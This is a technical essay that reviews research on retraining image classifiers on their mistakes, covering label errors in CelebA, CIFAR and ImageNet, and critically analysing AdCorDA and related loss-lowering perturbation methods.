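In boosting, a new classifier can concentrate on earlier failures because the earlier classifiers still vote on the final answer. In fine-tuning, a single network has to learn from its mistakes without forgetting what it already gets right. Forgetting is a real danger for the yes-or-no networks in the face study because the correct label for every mistake is the opposite of the network's answer. A network trained only on its mistakes could get them all right by reversing every answer it gives, so the training set also has to include ordinary images.

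Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial training to hard-example mining, which has worked well in object detection. A detector examines a huge number of image regions, most of which are background that it soon learns to classify correctly. Selecting the regions it mistakes for objects keeps the easy ones from dominating the training. The labels in object detection are also fairly reliable, because it is usually clear that a patch of sky is not a pedestrian.

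In the linear example, a mistake with a margin of −1 pulled about six times as hard as a correctly classified image with a margin of 2, even without extra weight. AdaBoost's factor of 19 would make it pull more than 100 times as hard, which is useful only if the mistake's label is right.

Suppose that 3% of the labels in a training set of 50,000 images are wrong, and that a network's predictions differ from the labels on 2,500 images, including 1,000 of the 1,500 with wrong labels. Then 40% of its apparent mistakes would teach it an error. One AdaBoost step would raise the wrong labels' share of the total weight from 3% to about 20%. Whether this kind of retraining helps therefore depends mainly on how many of the network's apparent mistakes are real.

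### What counts as a mistake in CelebA

In their figure of 73% for correctable mistakes, Rozsa and colleagues count every disagreement with CelebA's labels as a mistake. The dataset's creators say only that a professional labelling company assigned the labels. As *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) points out, the documentation contains little about how the labellers resolved ambiguous cases or how consistent they were.

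In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 random CelebA images. (Günther and Boult, two of the researchers behind the face study, took part.) The annotators disagreed on only three images for "Eyeglasses", but on 512 for "High Cheekbones" and 490 for "Pointy Nose", which is no better than random guessing. They agreed on at least 95% of images for only 12 of the 40 attributes. Across all attributes, they disagreed on 7,081 of 40,000 decisions, or 17.7%. The face networks disagreed with CelebA on 9.5% of decisions, but this doesn't show that they classify faces better than people do, because they could learn the labelling company's habits from 160,000 images, while the annotators had only the attribute names and their own idea of what each meant.

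Duplicate images can reveal some label errors without anyone relabeling them. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of CelebA images that are copies of the same face picture, often with different brightness or other edits. Across all 40 attributes, the two copies' labels contradict each other 4.7% of the time. A network that gives both copies the same answer must disagree with one label in each contradictory pair, so its error rate on these images can't be lower than about 2.3%. If the duplicates are typical of CelebA, such contradictions account for about a quarter of the face networks' errors. Labels that are wrong on both copies would add to that share.

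Wu and colleagues also checked at least 500 "yes" and 500 "no" labels for each of the 12 attributes that people can label consistently. Two people labelled every image and settled disagreements by discussion. In *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) had done a smaller check with three evaluators and 50 labels of each kind per attribute. The overall rates in the table are estimates that weight Wu and colleagues' two error rates by how often each label occurs among the duplicates.

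| Attribute | "Yes" labels wrong (Wu) | "No" labels wrong (Wu) | All labels wrong (estimate) | "Yes" labels wrong (Terhörst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 8% |
| Wearing Hat | 5.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 32% |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Wearing Necktie | 30.0% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 28% |
| Gray Hair | 17.0% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 6% |
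| Mustache | 9.6% | 7.1% | 7.2% | 6% |
| No Beard | 1.2% | 39.2% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Wearing Earrings | 17.0% | 8.1% | 9.9% | 12% |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 1.6% | 20.9% | 11.5% | 12% |
| Wearing Necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% | 13.4% | 20% |

On average, nearly 6% of the labels for these attributes are wrong, even though these are the easy attributes. The errors are also unevenly split between positive and negative labels. CelebA's "not bald" labels are almost always right, but when it labels a man bald and a "Bald" network disagrees, the network has a fair chance of being right.

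The two checks disagree badly in places, most of all on "Goatee", where the error rate among "yes" labels is 57.4% in one and 6% in the other. Wu and colleagues suggest that short facial hair is ambiguous. They also judged cropped faces, which may cut out a necklace or tie that the original labellers could see. Some of the "errors" are therefore differences of definition or framing. But if a network is given only the crop, a label based on something outside it is as unhelpful as a wrong one.

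Other estimates use different units and can look more alarming than they are. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (Lingenfelter, Davis and Hand, 2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels. Each image has 40 labels, so this could be true even if less than 1% of all labels were wrong.

### Who is right when a classifier disagrees with CelebA?

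The rate of label errors among the images that a classifier gets "wrong" matters more here than the rate across the whole dataset. Lu and Zhong (2024), in *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, come close to measuring it. They asked LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images, 40 yes-or-no questions about each of 1,000 CelebA images. Its answers differed from the dataset's labels in 8,193 of 40,000 cases, which two reviewers then labelled again. The reviewers' labels matched the model's answers in 3,839 of those cases, or 47%. For "Blond Hair", they matched the model's answers in 116 cases and CelebA's labels in 14. For "Eyeglasses", they matched the model's answers in 2 cases and CelebA's labels in 28.

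We can't assume the 47% applies to the face networks. They were trained on CelebA's labels and learned some of the labelling company's habits, including bad ones, so their disagreements with the labels should be fewer and different. Many of the disputed cases are also matters of taste, including 774 for "Pale Skin" alone.

Labels are even more suspect when the network disagrees with them most confidently. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) reports that 15 of 100 random images from a part of CelebA had wrong labels. The researchers then ranked the images in that part by how strongly a classifier trained on other images contradicted their labels. Among the 100 most suspect images, 67 had wrong labels. Selecting the hardest examples from a dataset like this will therefore yield mostly labelling errors.

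### When the network has learned the errors

Wu and colleagues corrected one attribute, "Mouth Slightly Open", for the whole dataset. They labelled the test images by hand and trained several classifiers on parts of that set. They accepted the classifiers' labels for other images where the classifiers agreed and spot checks found few errors, and people labelled many of the rest. They then trained four different networks on the original and the cleaned labels.

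| Training labels | Test labels | Accuracy of the four networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 93.95% to 94.16% |
| Original | Cleaned | 85.17% to 85.98% |
| Cleaned | Original | 85.27% to 86.13% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 95.15% to 95.49% |

On the cleaned test labels, correcting the training labels raised accuracy by between 9 and 10 points, a far larger gain than any form of fine-tuning on adversarial images has produced on clean test images. Wu and colleagues emphasise a smaller improvement, from about 94% to about 95%, but those two figures come from different test labels. Some of the larger gain reflects the new definition of an open mouth that the cleaned training and test labels share, which counts a mouth holding a cigarette as open, for instance. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports a similar gain with the same cleaned labels. Fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 on them gave an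 F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, 10.18% better than fine-tuning on the original labels.

These results also let us estimate how many of a network's "mistakes" were correct answers. Cleaning increased the share of "open" labels from 48.3% to 63.4%, so at least 15% of the labels changed. A version of MOON trained on this attribute alone scored 94.1% on the original test labels and 85.9% on the cleaned ones. Its answers were the same both times, so the difference of about 8 points comes entirely from the changed labels. If cleaning also changed about 15% of the test labels, the network agreed with the wrong label on about 11.6% of the test images and contradicted it on about 3.5%. It disagreed with 5.9% of the original labels in all, so by this estimate roughly six in ten of its "mistakes" were correct answers.

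The network had also learned to reproduce about three quarters of the wrong labels, which was possible because the errors follow a pattern. *ProbLog4Fairness* found that they correlate with whether CelebA labels the face as smiling, blurry or having high cheekbones. Modelling those correlations recovered part of the gain without training on cleaned labels. Retraining on the network's mistakes can't repair these errors, because a prediction that matches a wrong label isn't counted as a mistake. It would instead give more weight to the wrong labels that the network had not reproduced.

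Checking the labels first would be affordable. Lu and Zhong collected commercial prices ranging from $530 to $2,420 for 40,000 labels, so getting a second label for each of the face study's 3,790 mistakes would cost about $50 to $230. If the error rate were 9.5% on all 160,000 training images, checking the roughly 600,000 mistaken decisions would cost about $8,000 to $37,000.

### CIFAR and ImageNet

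Labels of everyday objects are less subjective than labels of cheekbones. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten popular test sets for label errors. Their method estimates how many labels are wrong and flags that many images, choosing those with the lowest margins, computed from probabilities instead of scores. Five online workers then looked at each flagged image, and the researchers counted its label as wrong if fewer than three workers saw the labelled class in it.

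| Test set | Images flagged | Labels confirmed wrong | Share of flagged images | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |

The last column is a lower bound, because nobody checked the images that the method didn't flag. On CIFAR-10, four out of five of the most suspicious images had correct labels, so giving more weight to mistakes would do much less harm there than on ImageNet. Of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, 1,428 are simple mix-ups, where the workers agreed on a different class. In another 597 images they saw both the labelled class and the one the network preferred, and in the rest they saw neither or couldn't agree.

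The more accurate a network is, the larger the share of its mistakes that wrong labels can account for. The GoogLeNet that Rozsa and colleagues fine-tuned was wrong on about 31% of ImageNet's validation images. Even if it had disagreed with every wrong label that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed, those labels would account for less than a fifth of its mistakes. For a network with an error rate of 10.5%, they could account for more than half.

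*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined the mistakes of a network with three billion parameters. Earlier reviewers had listed all the acceptable classes for each image in a version of the validation set, and the network still made 676 apparent mistakes on about 20,000 images. Five experts reviewed every mistake and decided that in 298 cases (44%), the network was right, the case was unclear or the label was wrong. In the title's example, the network classified an unbaked bagel as "bagel", but the label was "dough".

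Wrong labels also make it harder to tell whether retraining worked. Northcutt and colleagues found that on mislabelled test images, larger networks tend to predict the original label more often than smaller ones do, and the corrected label less often. A network retrained on its mistakes could gain test accuracy in the same way, by learning the labellers' habits. In the study, correcting the test labels didn't change the ranking of the networks, but the researchers estimate that a ResNet-18 would overtake a ResNet-50 on corrected ImageNet labels if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%.

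### Mistakes with correct labels

The panel confirmed 378 of the 676 mistakes and rated 41% of these as major, meaning that a person who knows the classes would find the answer obviously wrong. In 64% of the confirmed mistakes, the network confused two similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. Another 14% showed something that has no class in ImageNet but resembles something that does, such as a chinchilla that the network called a hamster. In another 14%, the network seemed to rely on misleading cues such as the surroundings, and the remaining 8% showed unusual members of their class.

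Giving such images more weight could help the network tell similar breeds apart, but it is less clear what the network would learn from an image with a misleading background. Li and colleagues mapped which parts of 100 photographs from ImageNet-A influenced a network's answers. In about 70% of the photographs the network misclassified, the influential region did not overlap the object. In the linear classifier, a training step adds a multiple of the whole image to the weights, including the background. Training on a correctly labelled photograph of a stingray on dry land would therefore teach the network something about stingrays, but would also teach it to associate beaches with stingrays unless other images of beaches corrected this.

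The best argument for learning from difficult images comes from Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, who in 2020 estimated how much networks gain by memorising individual examples. They trained thousands of networks on random parts of a training set. For each training image, they compared how often networks trained with it and networks trained without it classified it correctly. A large difference means a network can learn the image only by memorising it. They measured each training image's influence on each test image in the same way.

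Many of the memorised images were unusual but correctly labelled, and each helped the network classify one or two similar images in the test set. On CIFAR-100, removing fewer than 1,000 such images from the 50,000 used for training lowered test accuracy by about 2.5 points. Removing the same number at random would barely have changed it. Feldman and Zhang chose the images for their influence on the same test set, which exaggerates the effect, but it is too large to dismiss. It suggests that rare images can improve accuracy much more than the same number of typical ones.

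Reweighting the network's mistakes would affect both rare and mislabelled images, because the network gets both wrong, with negative margins, until it memorises them. It would help the network learn an unusual stingray, but also learn that a clean-shaven man has a goatee. Feldman and Zhang's networks also memorised these images during normal training from scratch. If a converged network still gets an image wrong, it has failed to memorise that image at its existing weight, and the experiment doesn't show what a heavier weight late in training would do.

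### Tests of retraining on mistakes

In 2021, Evan Liu and colleagues tested the idea on CelebA itself, using a method they called Just Train Twice. They trained a network briefly, collected the training images it got wrong, then trained a second network, giving those images much more weight. The task was to recognise blond hair. Blond men are rare in CelebA, and a normally trained network often misses them.

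| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| More weight on mistakes | 88.0% | 81.1% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by almost 34 points, but average accuracy fell by 7.6. The heavier weights probably made the network predict "blond" more readily for everyone, which helps with the few blond men but hurts with the many people with other hair colours. Liu and colleagues chose their settings for the worst group, so milder weights would have reduced average accuracy less. Still, this is direct evidence that retraining a network on its mistakes can make it less accurate overall. For someone who cares mainly about a rare group, the gain there may be well worth the lower average.

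DeepXplore, a software-testing method that Kexin Pei and colleagues published in 2017, offers another source of mistakes. It takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an image until they disagree about it. The majority answer can then serve as the label, so no person has to look at the image. Pei and colleagues report that retraining on such images improved accuracy by up to 3%. However, the images are altered rather than natural, and the majority label is wrong when most of the networks make the same mistake. In the experiment with cleaned CelebA labels, all four networks had learned from the same faulty labels, so a vote among them would mostly have confirmed the errors.

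The most carefully controlled comparisons come from language, where people can write examples to fool a model. In 2021, Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to write reading-comprehension questions either with the goal of fooling a model or without a model involved. Models trained on the questions meant to fool a model usually did better on other sets of adversarial questions, but worse on a range of ordinary question sets from other sources. Because the assignment was random, differences between the writers can't explain the result. Questions that fool a model are a skewed sample of all questions, and a model trained on them adapts to that sample.

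Eric Wallace and colleagues got a better result with a different schedule. Their writers worked on a small set of passages for many rounds, and the researchers retrained the model between rounds so that the writers had to keep finding new weaknesses. Models trained on these examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test set than models trained on examples collected without a model. The repeated rounds probably matter because a single round samples the weaknesses of only one version of the model. The small set of passages may matter as much, since it let the writers cover the subject thoroughly. The expert-written test is also likely to be harder than everyday inputs, and so closer to the examples written to fool the model.

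## Do corrected natural adversarial examples help?

Rozsa and colleagues' second remedy is to fine-tune on images the network misclassified, after a small perturbation has corrected its answer. The closest test is in *AdCorDA* (Shen, Edalati and colleagues, 2024), which reached the idea by another route and doesn't cite the face study. Shen, Edalati and colleagues correct a network's mistakes on its training images, retrain it with the corrected versions, and report up to 5.23 percentage points more accuracy on unmodified test images. But they got nearly the same gain by deleting the mistakes instead, so most of the gain probably comes from the retraining itself.

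### Exchanging a change of input for a change of weights

A network multiplies its inputs by its weights, so one can often get the same output by changing either. Shen and colleagues start from the observation that for a small change $\delta x$ to an input, there is a change $\delta w$ to the weights with the same effect on the loss $L$:

$$L(x + \delta x, w) = L(x, w + \delta w).$$

If a perturbation lowers the loss on an image, the matching weight change should lower the loss on the unaltered image.

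Take a linear classifier with weights (2, −1) and an input (1, 3) with the label +1. The score is 2 − 3 = −1, so the classifier is wrong. Adding (0.6, −0.3) to the input raises the score to 0.5, and so does adding (0.15, 0.45) to the weights instead. The first is the shortest change to the input that gives this score, and the second is the shortest change to the weights.

The equivalence holds for one input at a time. The input change affects only this example, but the weight change affects every other input too, so repairing one mistake can easily cause another. For example, an input (1, 2.2) with the label −1 was classified correctly, with a score of −0.2. With the new weights its score is 0.94, which is wrong.

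In the linear case, the equivalence also leads back to ordinary training. The shortest matching weight change is

$$\delta w = \frac{w \cdot \delta x}{\|x\|^2} \, x,$$

which is a multiple of the uncorrected input. An ordinary training step on the raw mistake moves the weights in exactly this direction, so the correction only determines how far to go.

In *The activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks*, Feng and Tu (2022) derived a similar formula for the layers of a deep network and used it to study generalisation. They consider fully connected layers, which have more weights than output units, so infinitely many weight changes can reproduce the effect of an input change. They choose the smallest. By contrast, the first convolutional layer of a standard ResNet has 9,408 weights but computes 802,816 values for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so usually no change to its kernels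 will reproduce the full effect of an image perturbation. (Matching only the loss is easier, because that is a single condition.) Rozsa and colleagues explained in much the same way why further training fails to imitate a local correction.

Shen and colleagues thought that training with these equations would be too slow, so they replaced the second half of the exchange with ordinary retraining on a modified dataset. Their experiments therefore don't test the equivalence directly.

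### The five steps

AdCorDA stands for adversarial correction and domain adaptation. It works as follows:

1. Train a network in the usual way on a training set $T$.
2. Divide $T$ into the images that the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
3. Perturb each wrong image to make the network give the labelled class.
4. Combine the successfully corrected images with the images that were right from the start. This is the new training set $T'$, on which the network's accuracy is 100%. Discard the images that the attack failed to correct.
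5. Retrain the network, starting from its current weights, to adapt it from $T'$ back to $T$.

For the third step, they compare six attacks. Three push the image towards its labelled class: a single gradient step, up to five such steps, and decoupled direction and norm (DDN), which lengthens or shortens the perturbation until it finds roughly the smallest one that works. A fourth pushes the image away from the class the network currently predicts. A fifth pushes it towards the least likely class, which sometimes lowers the wrong answer's score more than the right answer's. The sixth uses no gradients and adds random black and white pixels (salt-and-pepper noise).

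Shen and colleagues don't require the corrections to be imperceptible, and they allow fairly large perturbations to save time. Some of their corrected images may therefore not meet the face study's definition of a natural adversarial example.

The fifth step uses Deep CORAL, a method by Baochen Sun and Kate Saenko for adapting a network from one kind of image (the source) to another (the target). Its loss is

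$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{4d^2} \, \|C_S - C_T\|_F^2.$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of the network's $d$ class scores on a batch of source images and a batch of target images. They record how much each score varies and which scores vary together. The subscript $F$ means squaring the differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices and adding them up.

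Sun and Saenko designed the method for target images without labels, so its standard form computes the classification loss only on source images. If AdCorDA does the same, the network never trains on the labels of the uncorrected mistakes, and those images affect it only through the covariance term.

That term can't carry much information about them. The ResNet-34 made only 80 mistakes on its 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the retraining used batches of 16, so about one target batch in 35 would contain a mistake. In the other batches, the two covariance matrices differ mainly by chance. Yet Shen and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to make the two terms about equal at the end of training. Chance differences between the matrices grow with the size of the scores, so the term probably penalizes large scores in general, which could improve accuracy by itself.

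### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Shen and colleagues used three ResNets and an EfficientNetV2-M, all pretrained to classify ImageNet. They first fine-tuned each network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 to get a baseline. They then applied AdCorDA with each attack, and also ran a version that deletes the mistakes from $T'$ instead of correcting them. They regard deletion as a kind of curriculum learning, in which a network learns from easy examples before hard ones.

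The figures are test accuracies averaged over three runs. The last column is the mean over the six attacks.

| Network and data | Baseline | Mistakes deleted | Best correction | Average correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.29% | 95.57% | 95.97% | 95.86% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 94.22% | 96.40% | 96.71% | 96.35% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.32% | 96.61% | 96.50% | 96.29% |
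| EfficientNetV2-M, CIFAR-10 | 97.15% | 97.76% | 97.86% | 97.80% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.04% | 80.27% | 80.99% | 80.85% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 78.41% | 82.98% | 83.64% | 83.21% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.74% | 83.89% | 83.25% | 83.05% |
| EfficientNetV2-M, CIFAR-100 | 86.88% | 87.36% | 88.00% | 87.79% |

Every network became more accurate. The ResNet-34 gained the most, rising from 78.41% to 83.64% on CIFAR-100, but deletion alone raised it to 82.98%, so correction accounts for at most 0.66 of the 5.23 points. For the ResNet-50, deletion gave higher accuracy than all six corrections on both datasets.

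Averaged over the eight rows, deletion raised accuracy by 2.47 points, and the average correction added another 0.05. The best of the six corrections did better, but choosing it by test accuracy favours correction even if the attacks differ only by chance. The best result for the ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 may also be a copying error, because the published table gives 96.71% as both the validation and test accuracy for DDN and as the validation accuracy for the five-step attack. The other five corrections for that network did worse than deletion.

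The strongest evidence for correction comes from the ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, where DDN finished 0.66 points above deletion, far more than the reported spread between runs (0.06 and 0.07). The ResNet-50 is equally good evidence against correction, since DDN finished 0.86 points below deletion, with spreads of 0.07 and 0.22.

### Does it matter how many mistakes get corrected?

The six attacks differ enormously in how many mistakes they correct, which gives another way to check whether the corrected examples matter. These are the results for the ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, which got 2,538 training images wrong:

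| Treatment of the mistakes | Mistakes corrected | Accuracy on original training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, before retraining | – | 94.36% | 78.41% |
| Deleted | 0 | 95.26% | 82.98% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 118 | 95.74% | 83.25% |
| Towards the least likely class | 370 | 96.05% | 82.69% |
| Away from the predicted class | 655 | 97.31% | 83.31% |
| One step towards the label | 1,207 | 97.40% | 83.11% |
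| Up to five steps towards the label | 2,490 | 99.21% | 83.26% |
| DDN | 2,538 | 99.97% | 83.64% |

The network does learn from the corrected examples. After training on them with DDN, its accuracy on the original, unperturbed training images rises to 99.97%, so it now correctly classifies nearly all the images it used to get wrong. In the face study, by contrast, continued training on the unaltered images left most of the correctable mistakes in place.

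Little of this carries over to new images. The five-step attack corrected 21 times as many mistakes as the random noise, but test accuracy was almost the same. On the ResNet-50, DDN brought training accuracy to 99.98%, compared with 98.34% after deletion, but test accuracy was lower. The network seems to have mostly memorised the images it used to misclassify, some of which are probably mislabelled.

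Even the success on the training images may not depend on the perturbation. Training on a minimally corrected image updates the network's weights in much the same direction as training on the original. Another 20 epochs on the *uncorrected* mistakes, with the same small batches, might have worked just as well, but Shen and colleagues report no such run.

### Where the gain probably comes from

Correction contributes little, but deleting mistakes is also an implausible source of the improvement, because so few images were deleted. The EfficientNetV2-M misclassified nine of its 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Deleting those nine (0.02% of the training set) and retraining raised its accuracy by 0.61 points, or 61 test images. Deleting 80 images (0.18%) from the same data and retraining the ResNet-34 raised its accuracy by 2.18 points, or 218 test images.

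(The counts are somewhat uncertain. The ResNet-34's average training accuracy of 99.43% implies about 257 mistakes, not 80, and for the ResNet-18 one entry lists more corrected images than mistakes. Even 257 images would be only 0.57% of the training set.)

The retraining changed several other things. Shen and colleagues trained the baselines for 100 epochs in batches of 128 (64 for the EfficientNet), at a fixed learning rate of 0.0001. AdCorDA adds 20 epochs in batches of 16 for the ResNets. These smaller batches give the retraining about 56,000 updates, compared with 35,000 in the whole baseline run. They also make each update noisier, which often helps a network generalise. Shen and colleagues also tuned the batch size, learning rate and weight decay, apparently only for the retraining, and they don't report the learning rate they chose.

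There is no control run that continues ordinary training on all 45,000 images with the same batches, learning rate and number of epochs. A second run could add the covariance term, with $T$ as both source and target. Without these runs, we can't tell how much of the 2.47 points comes from deletion. I would guess very little does on CIFAR-10. Deletion could matter more for the ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, where it removed 5.6% of the images.

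The choice of runs is another weakness. The random seeds decide how images are split between the training and validation sets. Shen and colleagues averaged over seeds 1, 2 and 5 and left out 3 and 4 because some attacks usually failed to correct any images with those seeds. Their averages therefore exclude the runs in which part of their method didn't work. The deletion results don't depend on the attacks, so Shen and colleagues could have reported those results for all five seeds.

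### Weak baselines

Other researchers have obtained higher accuracy by fine-tuning the same kind of network in the ordinary way. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* includes results for a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR.

| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, baseline | 94.32% | 79.74% |
| Shen and colleagues, mistakes deleted | 96.61% | 83.89% |
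| Shen and colleagues, best correction | 96.50% | 83.25% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning elsewhere | 97.20% | 85.02% |

The ordinary fine-tuning in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) beat the AdCorDA baseline by 2.9 and 5.3 points, and also beat every refined version. The set-ups differ. For example, Shen and colleagues held back 5,000 training images for validation, and they mention resizing and normalisation but no random crops or flips. Still, a better fine-tuning recipe seems to improve accuracy more than the whole AdCorDA procedure does.

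The low, constant learning rate is one likely reason for the weak baselines. *EfficientNetV2* (2021) describes fine-tuning on CIFAR for 10,000 steps (about 100 epochs) with a batch size of 512 and a learning rate that starts at 0.001 and then decays. The optimisers may differ, so the rates may not be directly comparable. But the largest gain in the AdCorDA experiments went to the ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, whose baseline was probably the furthest from fully trained. It still got 5.6% of its training images wrong, compared with 1% for the smaller ResNet-18.

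### Keeping the failed corrections

AdCorDA discards images that it fails to correct. Shen and colleagues kept the uncorrected images, in their perturbed form, in a separate comparison that used the attack that pushes images towards the least likely class. For the ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, this added about 2,100 images, and the gain over the baseline fell from 4.23 points to 2.28. For the ResNet-18, the gain fell from 3.39 points to 2.47.

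They suggest that the failed perturbations may have raised the loss instead of lowering it. This is likely, since there is no particular reason for an attack aimed at the least likely class to make the labelled one more likely. Many of these images may in effect be adversarial examples with their true labels, so the result provides little evidence about images that a perturbation moves part of the way towards the right answer.

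This variant is also the closest thing to a control, because it keeps all 45,000 images and follows the same retraining procedure. On CIFAR-10, where there were few mistakes, both networks kept about nine tenths of their gain. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-34 kept about half of its gain even though it trained on more than 2,000 unhelpfully perturbed images.

### Quantised networks

Quantisation stores a network's weights and activations as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers, which makes the network about four times smaller but slightly less accurate. Shen and colleagues quantised the baselines, corrected the quantised networks' mistakes, retrained, and quantised again. On CIFAR-100, the quantised ResNet-34 rose from 77.13% to 82.18%. Quantisation lowered accuracy by 0.81 points after the retraining, compared with 1.28 before.

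The pattern is the same as for the full networks. Deletion alone brought the quantised ResNet-34 to 81.94%, so correction added 0.24 points. On CIFAR-10, deletion (96.08%) did slightly better than the better of two corrections (96.05%). The ResNet-18 benefited more from correction, by 0.30 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 on CIFAR-100.

Shen and colleagues point out that the small quantised ResNet-34 is now more accurate than a normally trained ResNet-152, which takes up more than ten times as much memory. But that ResNet-152 reached only 81.52%, while the much smaller ResNet-50 reached 85.02% with ordinary fine-tuning elsewhere, so the comparison probably reflects how the large network was trained.

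### The robustness claim

AdCorDA also seems to make networks more robust. Under AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks that Suzuki and colleagues used, the ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 15.92% to 50.97%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that specialised methods do better, citing 55.54% on CIFAR-10 and 27.67% on CIFAR-100 for the same kind of network, but their own results look fairly close.

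However, they limited the attack to changes of 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about an eighth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so rounding would erase the perturbation when someone saved the picture. The two figures they cite appear to use the standard limit of 8/255, which is 63 times larger. At that limit, Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, report accuracies of 49.11% and 25.73% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, in the same range as the cited results. (AdCorDA enlarges the images from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives an attacker 49 times as many values to change. This makes a small limit more dangerous than usual, but doesn't make the figures comparable.)

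Correction didn't produce the robustness, either. The ResNet-18 reached 47.63% after deletion alone. On CIFAR-10, the EfficientNetV2-M reached 52.68% after deletion, but only 42.42% with DDN and 39.02% with salt-and-pepper noise.

### Loss-lowering perturbations in adversarial training

Several other groups have trained networks with perturbations that lower the loss, mostly to improve robustness. They usually perturb correctly classified images as well as mistakes, so many of their perturbations only make the network more confident in a correct answer. Most of their methods also penalise the difference between the network's outputs for two versions of an image, which makes the network less sensitive to the perturbation, whereas fine-tuning on a corrected image with its label tends to reward that sensitivity.

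Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness*, call such inputs collaborative examples. They create them by running PGD in reverse, so that each step lowers the loss. On an ordinary ResNet-18, this reduced the average loss on CIFAR-10 test images from about 0.2 to almost zero. Reducing the loss was harder on adversarially trained networks.

They then trained networks on clean images, with an added penalty for any difference between the outputs for a clean image and its collaborative version. Tao and colleagues had used a similar penalty to make it harder to covertly correct a network's mistakes. With the collaborative penalty, networks became considerably more robust without training on deliberately adversarial images, though less robust than with TRADES. Squeeze training, the full method, involves searching for one perturbation of each image that raises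 the loss and one that lowers it, then penalising the difference between the two outputs.

Methods like TRADES pull the network's output for an adversarial image towards its output for the original image, even when the network misclassifies the original. To address this, Dong and colleagues pull it towards the output for an "inverse adversarial example", a version of the image altered to lower the loss. To save time, they learn one perturbation for each class and add it to all images of that class.

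The table compares both methods with standard adversarial training and TRADES. All networks are ResNet-18s, and the robust figures are for AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Source | Method | CIFAR-10, clean / robust | CIFAR-100, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Adversarial training | 82.78% / 47.63% | 57.27% / 24.60% |
| Li and colleagues | TRADES | 82.41% / 49.37% | 57.94% / 24.71% |
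| Li and colleagues | Squeeze training | 83.10% / 50.50% | 58.44% / 25.61% |
| Dong and colleagues | Adversarial training | 83.80% / 47.68% | 57.39% / 23.18% |
| Dong and colleagues | TRADES | 82.45% / 48.88% | 54.36% / 23.14% |
| Dong and colleagues | Inverse examples | 85.01% / 49.11% | 59.55% / 25.73% |

Loss-lowering perturbations improved both clean and robust accuracy in both studies. The squeeze-training results are averages of seven runs with narrow confidence intervals, so that improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gains are relative to other robust networks. An ordinary ResNet-18 classifies about 94% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and these methods recover only one or two percentage points of the accuracy that adversarial training loses.

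An ablation by Dong and colleagues compared computing a loss-lowering perturbation for each image with computing one for each class. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 83.97% with per-image perturbations to 85.19% with per-class ones, although robust accuracy fell slightly. They suggest that a shared perturbation averages out the peculiarities of single images. AdCorDA tailors each perturbation to one mistake, which would keep those peculiarities.

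Zhou and colleagues come closer to the face study's proposal because they train the classifier on some labelled images that have been perturbed to lower their loss. A small second network determines whether to perturb each image to lower or raise its loss, based on features such as its current loss and margin. This network is trained using 300 correctly labelled images per class. In their ablation on CIFAR-10, allowing both directions raised clean accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1%, and also varying the size of the perturbations raised it to 86.1%.

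They then gave 20% of the training images wrong labels. The second network chose to perturb most of these towards their wrong labels, and the classifier reached 85.4% clean accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the best rival. Here the loss-lowering perturbation is useful because it makes the classifier learn *less* from an image, while AdCorDA uses it to teach the classifier the label. (Zhou and colleagues also report a robust accuracy of about 71%, some 20 points above the results in the table. They used an attack with only ten steps, and a stronger one would probably bring that figure down a lot.)

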